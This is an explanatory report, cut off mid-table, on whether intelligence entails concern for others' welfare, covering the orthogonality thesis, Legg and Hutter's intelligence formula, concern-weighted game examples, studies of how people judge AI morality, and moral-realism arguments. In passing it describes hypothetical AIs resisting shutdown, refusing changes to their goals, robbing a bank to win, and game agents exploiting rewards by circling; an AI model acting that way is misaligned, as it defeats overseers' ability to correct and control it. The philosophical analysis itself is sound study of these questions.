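# Does intelligence require caring about the welfare of others?

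## What the question asks

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether an intelligent being must care about others. Socrates held that virtue is a kind of knowledge, so nobody does wrong knowingly. David Hume held that reason only serves the passions. On that view, a person could reason perfectly and care about no one. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers took up the dispute when they began to ask how a machine far more capable than people would treat them. Some expect such a machine to be wise enough to be kind. Others hold the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake.

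People who disagree about this are often answering different questions. The claim that intelligence brings concern for others can be about what "intelligence" means, how minds develop, whether the two tend to go together on average, or how intelligent agents act. Evidence can refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

### The terms

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered 70-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They used the recurring features to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This report uses that definition except where an author means something broader. It includes learning, planning and persuasion, since all of them help an agent achieve its goals, and it doesn't restrict what those goals are.

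Concern means giving weight to another's welfare for its own sake. A landlord who repairs a boiler only because a tenant who ends up in hospital would stop paying rent has no concern in this sense. A landlord who would make the repair anyway, for the tenant's sake, has some. Both cooperate, because cooperation is behaviour that benefits others or the group, whatever its motive. Manipulation is influencing others by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, to get what one wants from them.

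Safe behaviour is conduct that does not seriously harm others, even when harm would serve the agent's goal and go unpunished. The condition about unpunished harm is the most demanding, since the landlord who cares only about rent is harmless only while the rent depends on it. Safe behaviour is different from cooperation, because two companies that fix prices cooperate with each other but harm their customers. Concern for others does not guarantee safe behaviour either. A parent may do terrible things to strangers for the sake of a child.

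### Four claims

With those terms in hand, the four claims are:

- Definition: intelligence includes concern, as part of what the word means.
- Development: intelligence cannot develop without concern.
- Correlation: more intelligent agents tend to have more concern.
- Conduct: intelligent agents will behave well whether or not they have concern.

The claim that intelligence includes concern for others by definition has to be tested against usage, because no experiment can refute a definition. If competent speakers can call a cruel strategist intelligent without contradicting themselves, the word's meaning does not include concern for others. Most of the definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection fit that usage. The psychologist Cyril Burt described intelligence as "intellectual and not emotional or moral". Another psychologist, Stoddard, included "social value" in a list of seven marks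 of intelligent activity, but an activity can have social value even if the person doing it has no concern for others.

Some recent authors want a richer concept of intelligence. Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, argues that intelligence is fundamentally adaptation, so behaviour that endangers the species, such as heating the climate, is unintelligent however well the people responsible do on tests. But this standard concerns results, so a person could meet it out of pure self-interest. Sternberg also points out a problem with his own earlier attempt, which added creative, practical and wisdom-based skills to analytical ones. Unless wisdom were a necessary condition, someone who designed a working weapon able to destroy civilisation would still count as rather intelligent.

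Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, explain intelligence in terms of care. They define stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its best state, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find and seek that relief. On these definitions, an agent's intelligence depends largely on what it can care about. A bacterium manages the sugar around it, while a human can work towards things that will happen after death. The researchers argue that an agent which takes on the stress of others necessarily widens its range of goals. That may be so, but an agent could also have an enormous range of goals without caring about anyone's welfare, for example if it were set on covering a continent with paperclips.

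The best objection to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals is that the definition isn't neutral. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. They argue that treating intelligence purely as a means to whatever ends an agent has is a value-laden choice, and that one could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. They are right that this is a choice, but a machine that can out-plan everyone and cares about no one would be just as dangerous if our definition required concern for others and we therefore didn't call it intelligent.

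The developmental claim is about facts, and a single highly intelligent agent that never had any concern for others would refute it. An adult who loses concern after a brain injury may have needed it to become intelligent while growing up, so injuries from early life are more informative. Fair and Fasko (2025), in *Intelligence and Moral Development*, cite research on children who suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex before the age of 16 months. These children had normal language and intelligence, but they went on to steal, behave in sexually aggressive ways and ignore punishment.

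*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a boy, B.W., who was born with a malformation in the same part of the brain. He scored 9 on a scale of callous and unemotional traits, while his three tested siblings each scored 1. He manipulated friends into letting him stay the night and went home with their toys and clothes. His verbal IQ was 94 and his non-verbal IQ was 116.

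These cases are evidence against the idea that ordinary human intelligence needs concern for others to develop. They are weaker evidence against the idea that exceptional intelligence needs it, because B.W. was not a genius, and his parents thought the defiance that began when he was six was out of character. A defender could also argue that the necessary concern can come from other people, since B.W. had caring parents and perhaps no human child becomes intelligent without somebody's concern. Refuting that version would require an intelligent agent produced by a process that involved no concern at any point.

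One callous genius would refute the developmental claim but not the claim of correlation, just as one short basketball player does not refute the claim that basketball players tend to be tall. To refute a correlation, researchers need a large, representative sample in which concern does not rise with intelligence, and they need to measure concern itself, not skill at moral reasoning. The human evidence that Fair and Fasko review is poor by that standard, and the findings conflict. In 1941 Wiggam reported a study of more than 10,000 students aged 8 to 16 in which the brighter ones were more honest. Beißert and Hasselhorn tested 129 German children aged 6 to 8 and found no link between intelligence and moral motivation.

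Wiggam explains the honesty by saying that bright children choose the right conduct because they see that it promises the best consequences. If "best" means best for the child, the honesty is evidence of prudence, and it bears on the claim about conduct rather than the claim about caring. A correlation among humans may also come from things humans share, such as long childhoods among relatives, and then we could not infer that it holds for machines.

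A capable agent that seriously harms others when it gains by doing so would refute the claim about conduct. Such agents are not hard to find among people. Defenders of the claim usually reply that these people were not intelligent enough, and that a more intelligent agent would have seen that harming others doesn't benefit it in the end. No evidence could refute this reply unless the defenders say how much intelligence is enough, and in what circumstances. A fair test needs an agent with power over others, something to gain by hurting them, and no prospect of getting caught, because a merely prudent agent would behave as well as a kind one in front of witnesses.

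### A game with a concern weight

The prisoner's dilemma, game theory's best-known model of a conflict between individual and common interest, makes the difference between concern and cooperation precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2003) describes two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, whom the police hold in separate cells. Each must choose whether to confess or stay silent, and each cares much more about their own freedom than about the other's welfare. This low concern is an assumption of the story, so one can change it and ask what happens.

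Staying silent is the cooperative move and confessing is defection. Suppose the game lasts one round and has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who counts only its own payoff should defect. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 4 instead of 3, and against a defector it earns 1 instead of 0. Two such players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

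Now let the player value an outcome at its own payoff plus λ times the other's payoff. The number λ is the concern weight. At λ = 0 the player is indifferent to the other, at λ = 1 it counts the other's payoff as much as its own, and a negative λ is spite. There are two cases to check:

- If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3λ and defecting is worth 4 + 0λ. Cooperating is better when 3λ > 1, that is, when λ > 1/3.
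- If the other defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 4λ and defecting is worth 1 + λ. Cooperating is better when 3λ > 1, which is again λ > 1/3.

So when λ is above one third, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. The threshold is the same in both cases because, with these payoffs, cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, and the threshold is the loss divided by the gain. With other payoffs, the thresholds can differ. If the reward for defecting on a cooperator were 5, they would be 2/3 against a cooperator and 1/4 against a defector, and for any λ in between, the better move would depend on what the other player did.

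Intelligence does not appear in the formula. A more intelligent player will work out the better move more reliably, but for anyone with λ below 1/3 that move is to defect, even if they have genuine concern for the other player. At λ = 0.2, for example, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3.6 and defecting is worth 4. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation is weak evidence of concern, because a player with λ = 0 may cooperate to avoid retaliation.

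It also matters whom the concern is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the payoffs need not represent self-interest, and people rationally pursuing any goals can fall into the same trap. Two fundraisers could ruin a joint campaign this way if each cares about those their own charity helps but is indifferent to the other's charity, so that the λ between their causes is zero.

### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

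These distinctions matter more if people fail to make them in practice. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies, with 3,895 participants, that tested whether people make them. Myers and Everett pre-registered all nine, publicly fixing their plans before collecting the data. Four were pilots about AI alone. In the five main studies, British participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom.

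In one of the main studies, 695 participants read about an agent described as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. They rated the highly intelligent agents as more moral, and the difference in described intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings not explained by other factors. In another study, 739 participants rated an agent, read that a breakthrough had raised its intelligence from very low to superhuman, and then rated it again. Moral ratings rose, and they rose more for the AI than for the man, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale.

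A sceptic could call this harmless because a cleverer machine would surely know more about morality, so the later studies asked separately about moral competence (knowing the norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, explaining a judgement) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help, and to be fair). They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards. Intelligence had a larger effect on perceived competence, but when a breakthrough made the agent more intelligent, perceived moral motivation also rose, by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for the human. In the final study, 365 people said directly how much the breakthrough itself would change the agent, and on average they expected it to increase moral motivation in both. This is a causal form of the claim that intelligence and concern are correlated,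 and participants made it even though the definition of intelligence they were given excluded concern.

In the final study, participants expected higher intelligence to raise trustworthiness by 0.78 standard deviations for the AI and 0.22 for the human, and those who expected a larger gain in moral motivation also expected a larger gain in trustworthiness. But higher intelligence made the AI seem slightly less dangerous, equally dangerous, or more dangerous, depending on the study. In the final study, participants expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so they had not fully accepted the claim about conduct.

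The effects are large and held up across several designs, but they all come from short written descriptions and self-reported ratings. One of the three questions about motivation was about how unbiased and impartial the agent was, and some participants may have read it as a question about accuracy. Participants may also have assumed that the machine had a responsible developer. Myers and Everett doubt this because, in the stories, the change came only from a breakthrough in intelligence, and because the effect also appeared for Tom.

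They add that among AI systems now in use, the more capable ones tend to agree more with human moral judgements, and they attribute this mostly to deliberate and expensive safety training. If so, the participants' guess is roughly right today, but for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, and it would be wrong about a capable model released without that training. People who credit intelligence may also see less need to pay for the training.

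## Why ability and goals can come apart

On average, participants in Myers and Everett's studies expected a machine's motives to improve as it became more intelligent. If the orthogonality thesis is true, greater intelligence does not guarantee better motives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. An agent that searches for good plans needs some way to rank them, and the search can run equally well with any ranking. So a machine could apply enormous intelligence to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to take one of Bostrom's examples.

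The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception concerns how the agent treats others.

The idea goes back to Hume, whose view implies that a machine could believe every truth about right and wrong and still have no motive to act on it. In *Arguing orthogonality published form*, Stuart Armstrong compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent, but notes that the thesis is narrower because it concerns only problem-solving ability and final goals. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. A strong enough desire might outweigh those beliefs, or a machine might be extremely intelligent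 without ever forming them.

Bostrom avoids the word "rational" because some philosophers use it to mean more than skill at reaching goals. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday, and thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner, and planning skill is what matters for predicting what a powerful machine will do.

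### Possible, not likely

The thesis is only that such agents are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that this doesn't mean anyone could easily give a superintelligent machine an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the thesis is that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

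Readers often take the orthogonality thesis to be stronger than it is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that unfriendly machines are possible from the claims that there is a substantial chance of building one and that an agent's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals. The essay's author ran a small poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are tiny, and the author admits that respondents may have misread the first poll, but it is reasonable to worry that people misunderstand the thesis, because "orthogonal" sounds like "uncorrelated". Concern for others could be separable from intelligence in principle and still accompany it in nearly every machine built, because nearly every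 developer wants machines to have that concern.

So the thesis contradicts the claim that intelligence includes concern by definition, but not the claim that the two are correlated. It doesn't settle the developmental claim either, since an agent can be logically possible even if no learning or training process would ever produce it. Bostrom sometimes goes further, as when he says that a machine that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. That is a prediction about engineering, and the thesis could still be true if it were wrong.

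### A measure that leaves out other people

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition of intelligence into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

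The symbols are:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that does the same for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ.
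- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earned very high rewards in one fairly complex environment but would fail in almost every other, so its universal intelligence score, Υ, is very low.

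No symbol in the formula stands for anyone else's welfare. An environment can include other people, but what happens to them changes V only if the rewards depend on it. Legg and Hutter's example of the Two Coins Game can illustrate this. A player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and, if right, keeps both coins, worth a dollar in total. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so an intelligent player always guesses one.

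In a variant of this game, a bystander gets a painful shock whenever the player guesses one. If the payments stay the same, guessing one is still worth 50 cents a round on average and the alternatives are worth 25 cents, so the highest-scoring player keeps shocking the bystander. If a shock cancels the payment, guessing one is worth nothing and the same player switches to another guess. The player can see the shocks in both versions. E contains both, along with versions that pay extra for shocks. An agent that never shocked anyone would lose reward in some versions and never do better than an ideal reward-seeker, so it would be slightly less intelligent by this measure.

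*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) names two problems with the measure. The scores depend on the choice of reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs, because a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. An agent's score also depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Both problems affect how the measure treats concern for others. Somebody could give kind agents the top scores just by choosing a reference machine on which the shortest programs describe environments that reward kindness. And an environment containing anything like a human society presumably takes a long program to describe, so how an agent treats people would hardly change its score.

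Legg and Hutter's formula shows that one can define general ability precisely without mentioning anyone's welfare. But it is not evidence for the orthogonality thesis, because they built the separation between ability and goals into the formula by letting the environment supply the goal. An agent that ignored the rewards and pursued its own goal would score poorly, however cleverly it did so.

### One planner with three goals

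The separation is easier to see in an agent that has its own goal. Take a planner that has found three plans and values them using a concern weight λ, as in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Plan | Own payoff | Others' payoff | Value at λ = 0 | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −8 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 2 | −20 | 2 | −18 | 22 |

With λ = 0 the planner picks A. With λ = 1 it picks B, and with λ = −1 it picks C, accepting a payoff 8 lower than it would get from A so that others lose more. Only λ, one number in the scoring rule, differs between these cases. The planner still lists the plans, predicts their payoffs and picks the plan with the highest value.

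Improving the planner's search ability makes it more harmful if it is indifferent to others and more helpful if it cares about them. Suppose it also finds plan D, with payoffs (12, −30), and plan E, with payoffs (6, 9). At λ = 0, it switches from A to D, and others lose 30 instead of 8. At λ = 1, it switches from B to E, and others gain 9 instead of 2.

The spiteful planner needs to understand others' welfare exactly as well as the caring one does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that the capacity to hold a goal is a capacity to choose between that goal and its negation. In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that pursuing a goal for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means to something else. A person who had to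 sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family would work out how to make them efficiently, however boring the cubes were. If the same calculations drove a machine's actions directly, the machine would make cubes for their own sake. This is a good argument that such a mind could exist, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it doesn't show which goals are easy or hard to instil.

Anyone can change the planner's search without changing its scoring rule, or the reverse. Ability and goals may not be so easy to separate in real minds, and the more interesting objections to the thesis start from that possibility.

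### Whether an intelligent agent would question its goals

The planner doesn't evaluate whether its λ is right, though a person might. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that a machine intelligent enough to escape human control would also question its goals. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes reconsidering what matters. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out orders, while an army general has to keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but they think the usual warnings about superintelligence depend on general intelligence.

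Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, such a program can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. But it never seems to conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They argue that a program that can reason about its power supply should also be able to ask whether winning is worth pursuing.

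In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that a planner could question its goal, but replies that it would use its current goal to find the answer. Suppose the planner with λ = 0 considers changing to λ = 1. It predicts that it would then choose B and get 7 for itself, when it could get 10 from A. Its current goal counts that as a loss, so it rejects the change. The planner with λ = 1 rejects becoming selfish for the same reason. It would then choose A, which it now values at 2, instead of B, which it now values at 9.

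Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful machine that might read the agent's code and promise it an enormous heap of paperclips if it gives up wanting paperclips. Similarly, suppose a trading partner could inspect the planner and would pay 6 extra only to a planner with λ = 1. The selfish planner would earn 13 by changing and 10 by staying the same, so it would acquire real concern for selfish reasons. This works only if others can check whether the planner has changed.

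Häggström argues that all intelligence is instrumental because it always serves some goal. He says humans change their goals more readily than a paperclip maximiser would because they are unsure what they want, not because they have a form of intelligence that the machine lacks. He admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. The argument would fail if there were an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover and feel compelled to follow.

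The reasoning "I do whatever serves my goal" fits an agent with one clear goal better than it fits people, who have many conflicting goals and sometimes revise them after reflection. A trained neural network may be more like a person in this respect. But Müller and Cannon's argument requires reflection to lead towards concern for others, and it can also lead away from it, as when someone reasons themselves out of pity for the sake of a political cause. They say that a superintelligent being might find some arguments for human extinction ethically persuasive, though they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. An agent that reached this conclusion after thoroughly questioning its goals might still be dangerous to people.

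### Whether selection favours some goals

Goals can also become more or less common without anyone reflecting on them, if agents with some goals outcompete agents with others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it. Its author doubts that such a machine would last, and expects competition among self-improving agents to favour those whose goals promote intelligence itself.

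The proposed mechanism is that a goal like making paperclips puts an agent at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human-scale idea, so an agent whose understanding of physics keeps changing has to keep working out what still counts as one. It also has to resist changes that would make it more capable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that values capability directly has to do neither. The author offers human history as weak evidence that narrow drives broaden as intelligence grows, since an urge to explore the next valley eventually led people to map the cosmic microwave background.

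One objection is that a paperclip maximiser can pursue intelligence as a means, and so get most of the same benefits. The author replies that this doesn't show that its goal would survive repeated self-modification. Another objection is that an agent with a narrow goal might win early and suppress every competitor. The author calls this the real crux, and answers that keeping power forever would take a great deal of intelligence. That is probably true, but the winner could use that intelligence to pursue its narrow goal. A reader also objected that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and that swarms of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might beat sophisticated ones. The author answers that ants are not competing with us for control of the world, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

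The argument rests more on analogies than on evidence, but the author says it would count against the argument if capable models kept their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world, or if agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that value intelligence.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't support the idea that intelligence brings concern for others, and the author says outright that love for humans doesn't follow from it. An agent that valued only its own growing capability would have a concern weight of zero for everyone else. The argument may even give a reason to expect less concern. "Human welfare" is at least as hard to define across changes in understanding as "paperclip", and a machine that cares about people has to give up some opportunities to grow. If competition removes goals that limit growth, it could remove concern for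 people as well as the goal of making paperclips.

### What a successful objection would have to show

The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that anyone objecting to the thesis must show that having or learning some problem-solving ability requires a particular final goal. Showing that a machine would be skilled at moral reasoning is not enough, because it could write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to follow their advice. But if no agent could learn to negotiate well without valuing the other side's welfare for its own sake, the thesis would have a serious exception.

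Dung thinks current AI research gives some evidence that an agent's abilities don't depend on its having particular goals. In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent by rewarding the results of its actions, and they can train it to excel at almost any reward they choose, provided the rewards don't come too rarely. Some agents trained on video games found ways to collect points by circling endlessly, and became very good at this pointless activity. But games are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether developers could use equally arbitrary rewards to train an agent to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. A trained agent's final goal also may not be what its developers rewarded, since a reward can shape behaviour without becoming the agent's goal.

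The newest scholarly challenge comes closer to meeting Dung's standard. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that an intelligence without values would run into the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which of countless facts and possible actions are relevant. A machine that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and how its countermeasures might interfere with each other, a list no computer could finish. Heylighen argues that large language models avoid this problem because they simultaneously learn from human text what people find plausible, useful and acceptable. For example, a language model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would not suggest human bodies as raw material. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

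Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, and on that definition the argument is convincing, because an agent needs some way to ignore most of what it could do. But a fox's systematic preferences direct its attention to rabbits without making it care about their welfare. To meet Dung's standard, Heylighen would have to show that an agent cannot focus on what is relevant unless it gives weight to the welfare of others.

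Language models learn a great deal of human morality along with human knowledge, which counts against Bostrom's forecast that simple, inhuman goals would be easier to build. But they learn it from text that contains more than one kind of morality. Heylighen says that a model's answers to different prompts may seem to imply different and even inconsistent values. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a user can write a goal into the prompt of a model that has had only its initial training on text, and get roughly what a person with that goal would have written. In both cases the apparent goal changes while the model's abilities stay the same, as the planner's abilities do when someone changes its λ.

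## Whether moral reasoning produces concern

Language models learn moral views from human writing, but a good enough reasoner might also work out for itself how it ought to treat others. For this reasoning to lead to concern, the reasoner must discover moral truths, accept them as truths about what it should do, and be motivated by them to act.

Suppose a woman reads about how farmers keep pigs, concludes that eating bacon is wrong, and stops. This process could have failed at any of the three steps. First, there may be no moral truths to discover, or she may not find them, since two people who start from different convictions can each make their views fully consistent and still disagree. Second, she may learn only what other people call wrong, as an anthropologist learns a village's taboos without adopting them. Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that a machine trained to predict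 human moral judgements would be in this position, because it wouldn't be questioning whether to act on its own motives. Third, she may sincerely believe that eating bacon is wrong and eat it anyway.

It is hard to explain why the last step should ever succeed. Beliefs are meant to fit the world and desires to change it, but as Sparks points out, moral judgements seem to do both. On the Humean theory of motivation, nothing can be both a belief and a desire. If moral judgements are beliefs, they will move only someone who already wants to do what is right. If they are desires, an agent can't discover them by better reasoning in the way it discovers facts. So moral reasoning can produce concern in an agent that starts with no moral motive only if the Humean theory is wrong.

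### Nagel, Parfit and Singer

Some philosophers have argued that indifference to others is a mistake in reasoning. Thomas Nagel's argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) starts from prudence. Someone who will need Italian for a trip next month has a reason to study it today, even if they don't feel like studying. If they saw no such reason, they would be treating next month as less real than today. Nagel thinks that ignoring other people is the same kind of mistake. If a stranger stands on your sore foot, you not only dislike it but also think the stranger has a reason to move. If that reason is simply that someone is in pain, you have the same reason to move when you are standing on the stranger's foot. Nagel is arguing that a concern weight of zero (λ = 0) is as irrational as giving no weight to one's own payoff next month.

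An egoist can consistently answer that everyone has a reason to protect their own feet. On this view, the stranger has a reason to want you to move, but you have no reason to do it. The egoist can therefore apply the same rule to everyone without caring about anyone else. Nagel later accepted that some reasons depend on whose they are, but he didn't think the reason to relieve pain was one of them.

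The two mistakes also differ in their practical effects. An agent that ignored its own future would be bad at almost anything that takes planning, so training or competition would tend to correct the fault. Ignoring other people's pain puts an agent at a disadvantage only where others can retaliate or its rewards depend on them. Even if Nagel is right that both are irrational, greater ability would reliably remove only the neglect of one's own future.

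In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, to show that a final goal can be irrational in itself. The man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, though he knows that the agony will be worse, that he will be the one to feel it, and that the days of the week are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he will hate the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit concludes that the man has no reason for his preference, because the fact that a pain will be on a Tuesday is not a reason to care less about it. In a companion case, a man cares about suffering less than a mile away and hardly at all about suffering further off.

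If some goals are irrational, perhaps a perfectly rational agent would not have them, and perhaps "it will happen to somebody else" is as poor a reason for ignoring pain as "it will be on a Tuesday". The second claim is more doubtful, because the line between oneself and others is not obviously arbitrary. Nobody else feels one's toothache. Parfit's example is also a problem for the hope that intelligence will correct bad goals. He stipulates that the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays has no false beliefs, so a cleverer version of him would have nothing to correct except the preference itself. If this preference is irrational, then someone can know all the facts and still be irrational in this way.

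Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) gives a more historical argument. Early humans cared about their relatives and about people who returned favours. Once they could argue, they had to justify their conduct to the group by appealing to standards that applied to everyone in it, because self-interest persuaded nobody else. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it carries people further than they meant to go. A standard that ignores who benefits gives them no reason to limit their concern to their tribe, or later to their nation or species.

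Singer's account of how concern grows in people is plausible, partly because it doesn't need reason to create concern from nothing. But that also means it gives less reason to expect concern to grow in other kinds of agent. A machine might have neither the attachments that Singer's early humans started with nor their need for their neighbours' approval. Consistency also doesn't require more concern, since someone who notices that they pamper dogs but eat pigs can become consistent by caring less about dogs.

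### The argument from moral realism

A more formal version of the route doesn't depend on any particular moral argument. Dung attributes it to work that Häggström published in 2018. It runs as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. A capable enough reasoner can know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it (motivational internalism).
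4. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what morality requires.

To show that the machine would behave safely, the argument must also assume that morality forbids serious harm to people and that the moral motive is stronger than the machine's other motives. Many internalists would reject the second assumption because they think other motives can outweigh moral ones. Others accept only a conditional version of premise 3, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

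The main premises have respectable support among philosophers. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study what morality is and how we could know about it, 65.35% accept or lean towards moral realism. On moral motivation, 41.18% accept or lean towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism, the view that someone can sincerely make a moral judgement and feel no pull to act on it. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, a breakdown of 1,429 answers from all specialisms, shows a similar split among philosophers in general, with 41.01% favouring internalism, 39.33% favouring externalism and 11.69% undecided.

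But the argument needs both realism and internalism, and fewer people accept both than accept either one. On Dung's figures, anywhere from about 7% to 41% of metaethicists could accept both. The share would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but it is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

Dung grants premise 3 in its strongest form and bases an objection on the amoralist, a standard character in this debate. The amoralist can explain what morality requires and gives others excellent moral advice, but feels no inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists deny that an amoralist who says "I ought to keep my promise" is making a real moral judgement, though they don't deny that such people could exist. Some say the amoralist uses "ought" to mean only "what people call obligatory". Others say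 the amoralist hasn't fully grasped the concept.

Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it makes no prediction about what a clever machine will do. If a superintelligence said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply only that the machine hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

A defender could answer that real moral knowledge requires motivation, so an unmoved machine would be missing a moral truth. That would contradict premise 2, since a superintelligence shouldn't have such gaps in its knowledge. This is the best reply available, but it makes premise 2 much harder to accept. A colour-blind chemist with a spectrometer can label and mix every paint correctly despite not seeing all the colours. An amoral machine could likewise predict every moral judgement people would make,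 including which of its actions would outrage them. Any ignorance that remained need not make it worse at achieving its goals, so pursuing them would give it no reason to learn what it was missing.

Dung reports that Peter Railton has suggested a connection that doesn't depend on these definitions. Railton hypothesizes that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, so that removing the first would seriously damage the second. If so, systems with high general intelligence would tend to be morally responsive by default, though there could be exceptions. Dung's point that moral skill doesn't guarantee moral motives applies here too, unless Railton's "responsiveness" includes acting on what one notices. If it does, the hypothesis needs evidence about motivation in particular.

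Dung also has to explain why people sometimes revise their final goals. Dung suggests that the truly final goals in humans may be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody loses through reasoning. Hunger strikers are a problem for this suggestion because they still feel hungry but refuse food on principle. Dung's safer answer is that humans and AI systems are very different, and that reflection might change goals in one but not the other.

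### Whether ethicists behave better

If moral reasoning improves conduct, people who do it for a living should behave better than their colleagues. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust spent years testing this. In *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014), they bring together 18 measures comparing professional ethicists with other philosophers and, in some cases, with professors in other departments.

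They checked library records for missing books, compared voting records, sent professors emails that seemed to come from students, and counted the cups left behind after conference sessions. Other data came from a 2009 survey. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, explain that they sent it to 980 professors in five American states and got 573 replies, from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. It asked first how good or bad various actions were, and then what the professors did themselves. Some of the results were:

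| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
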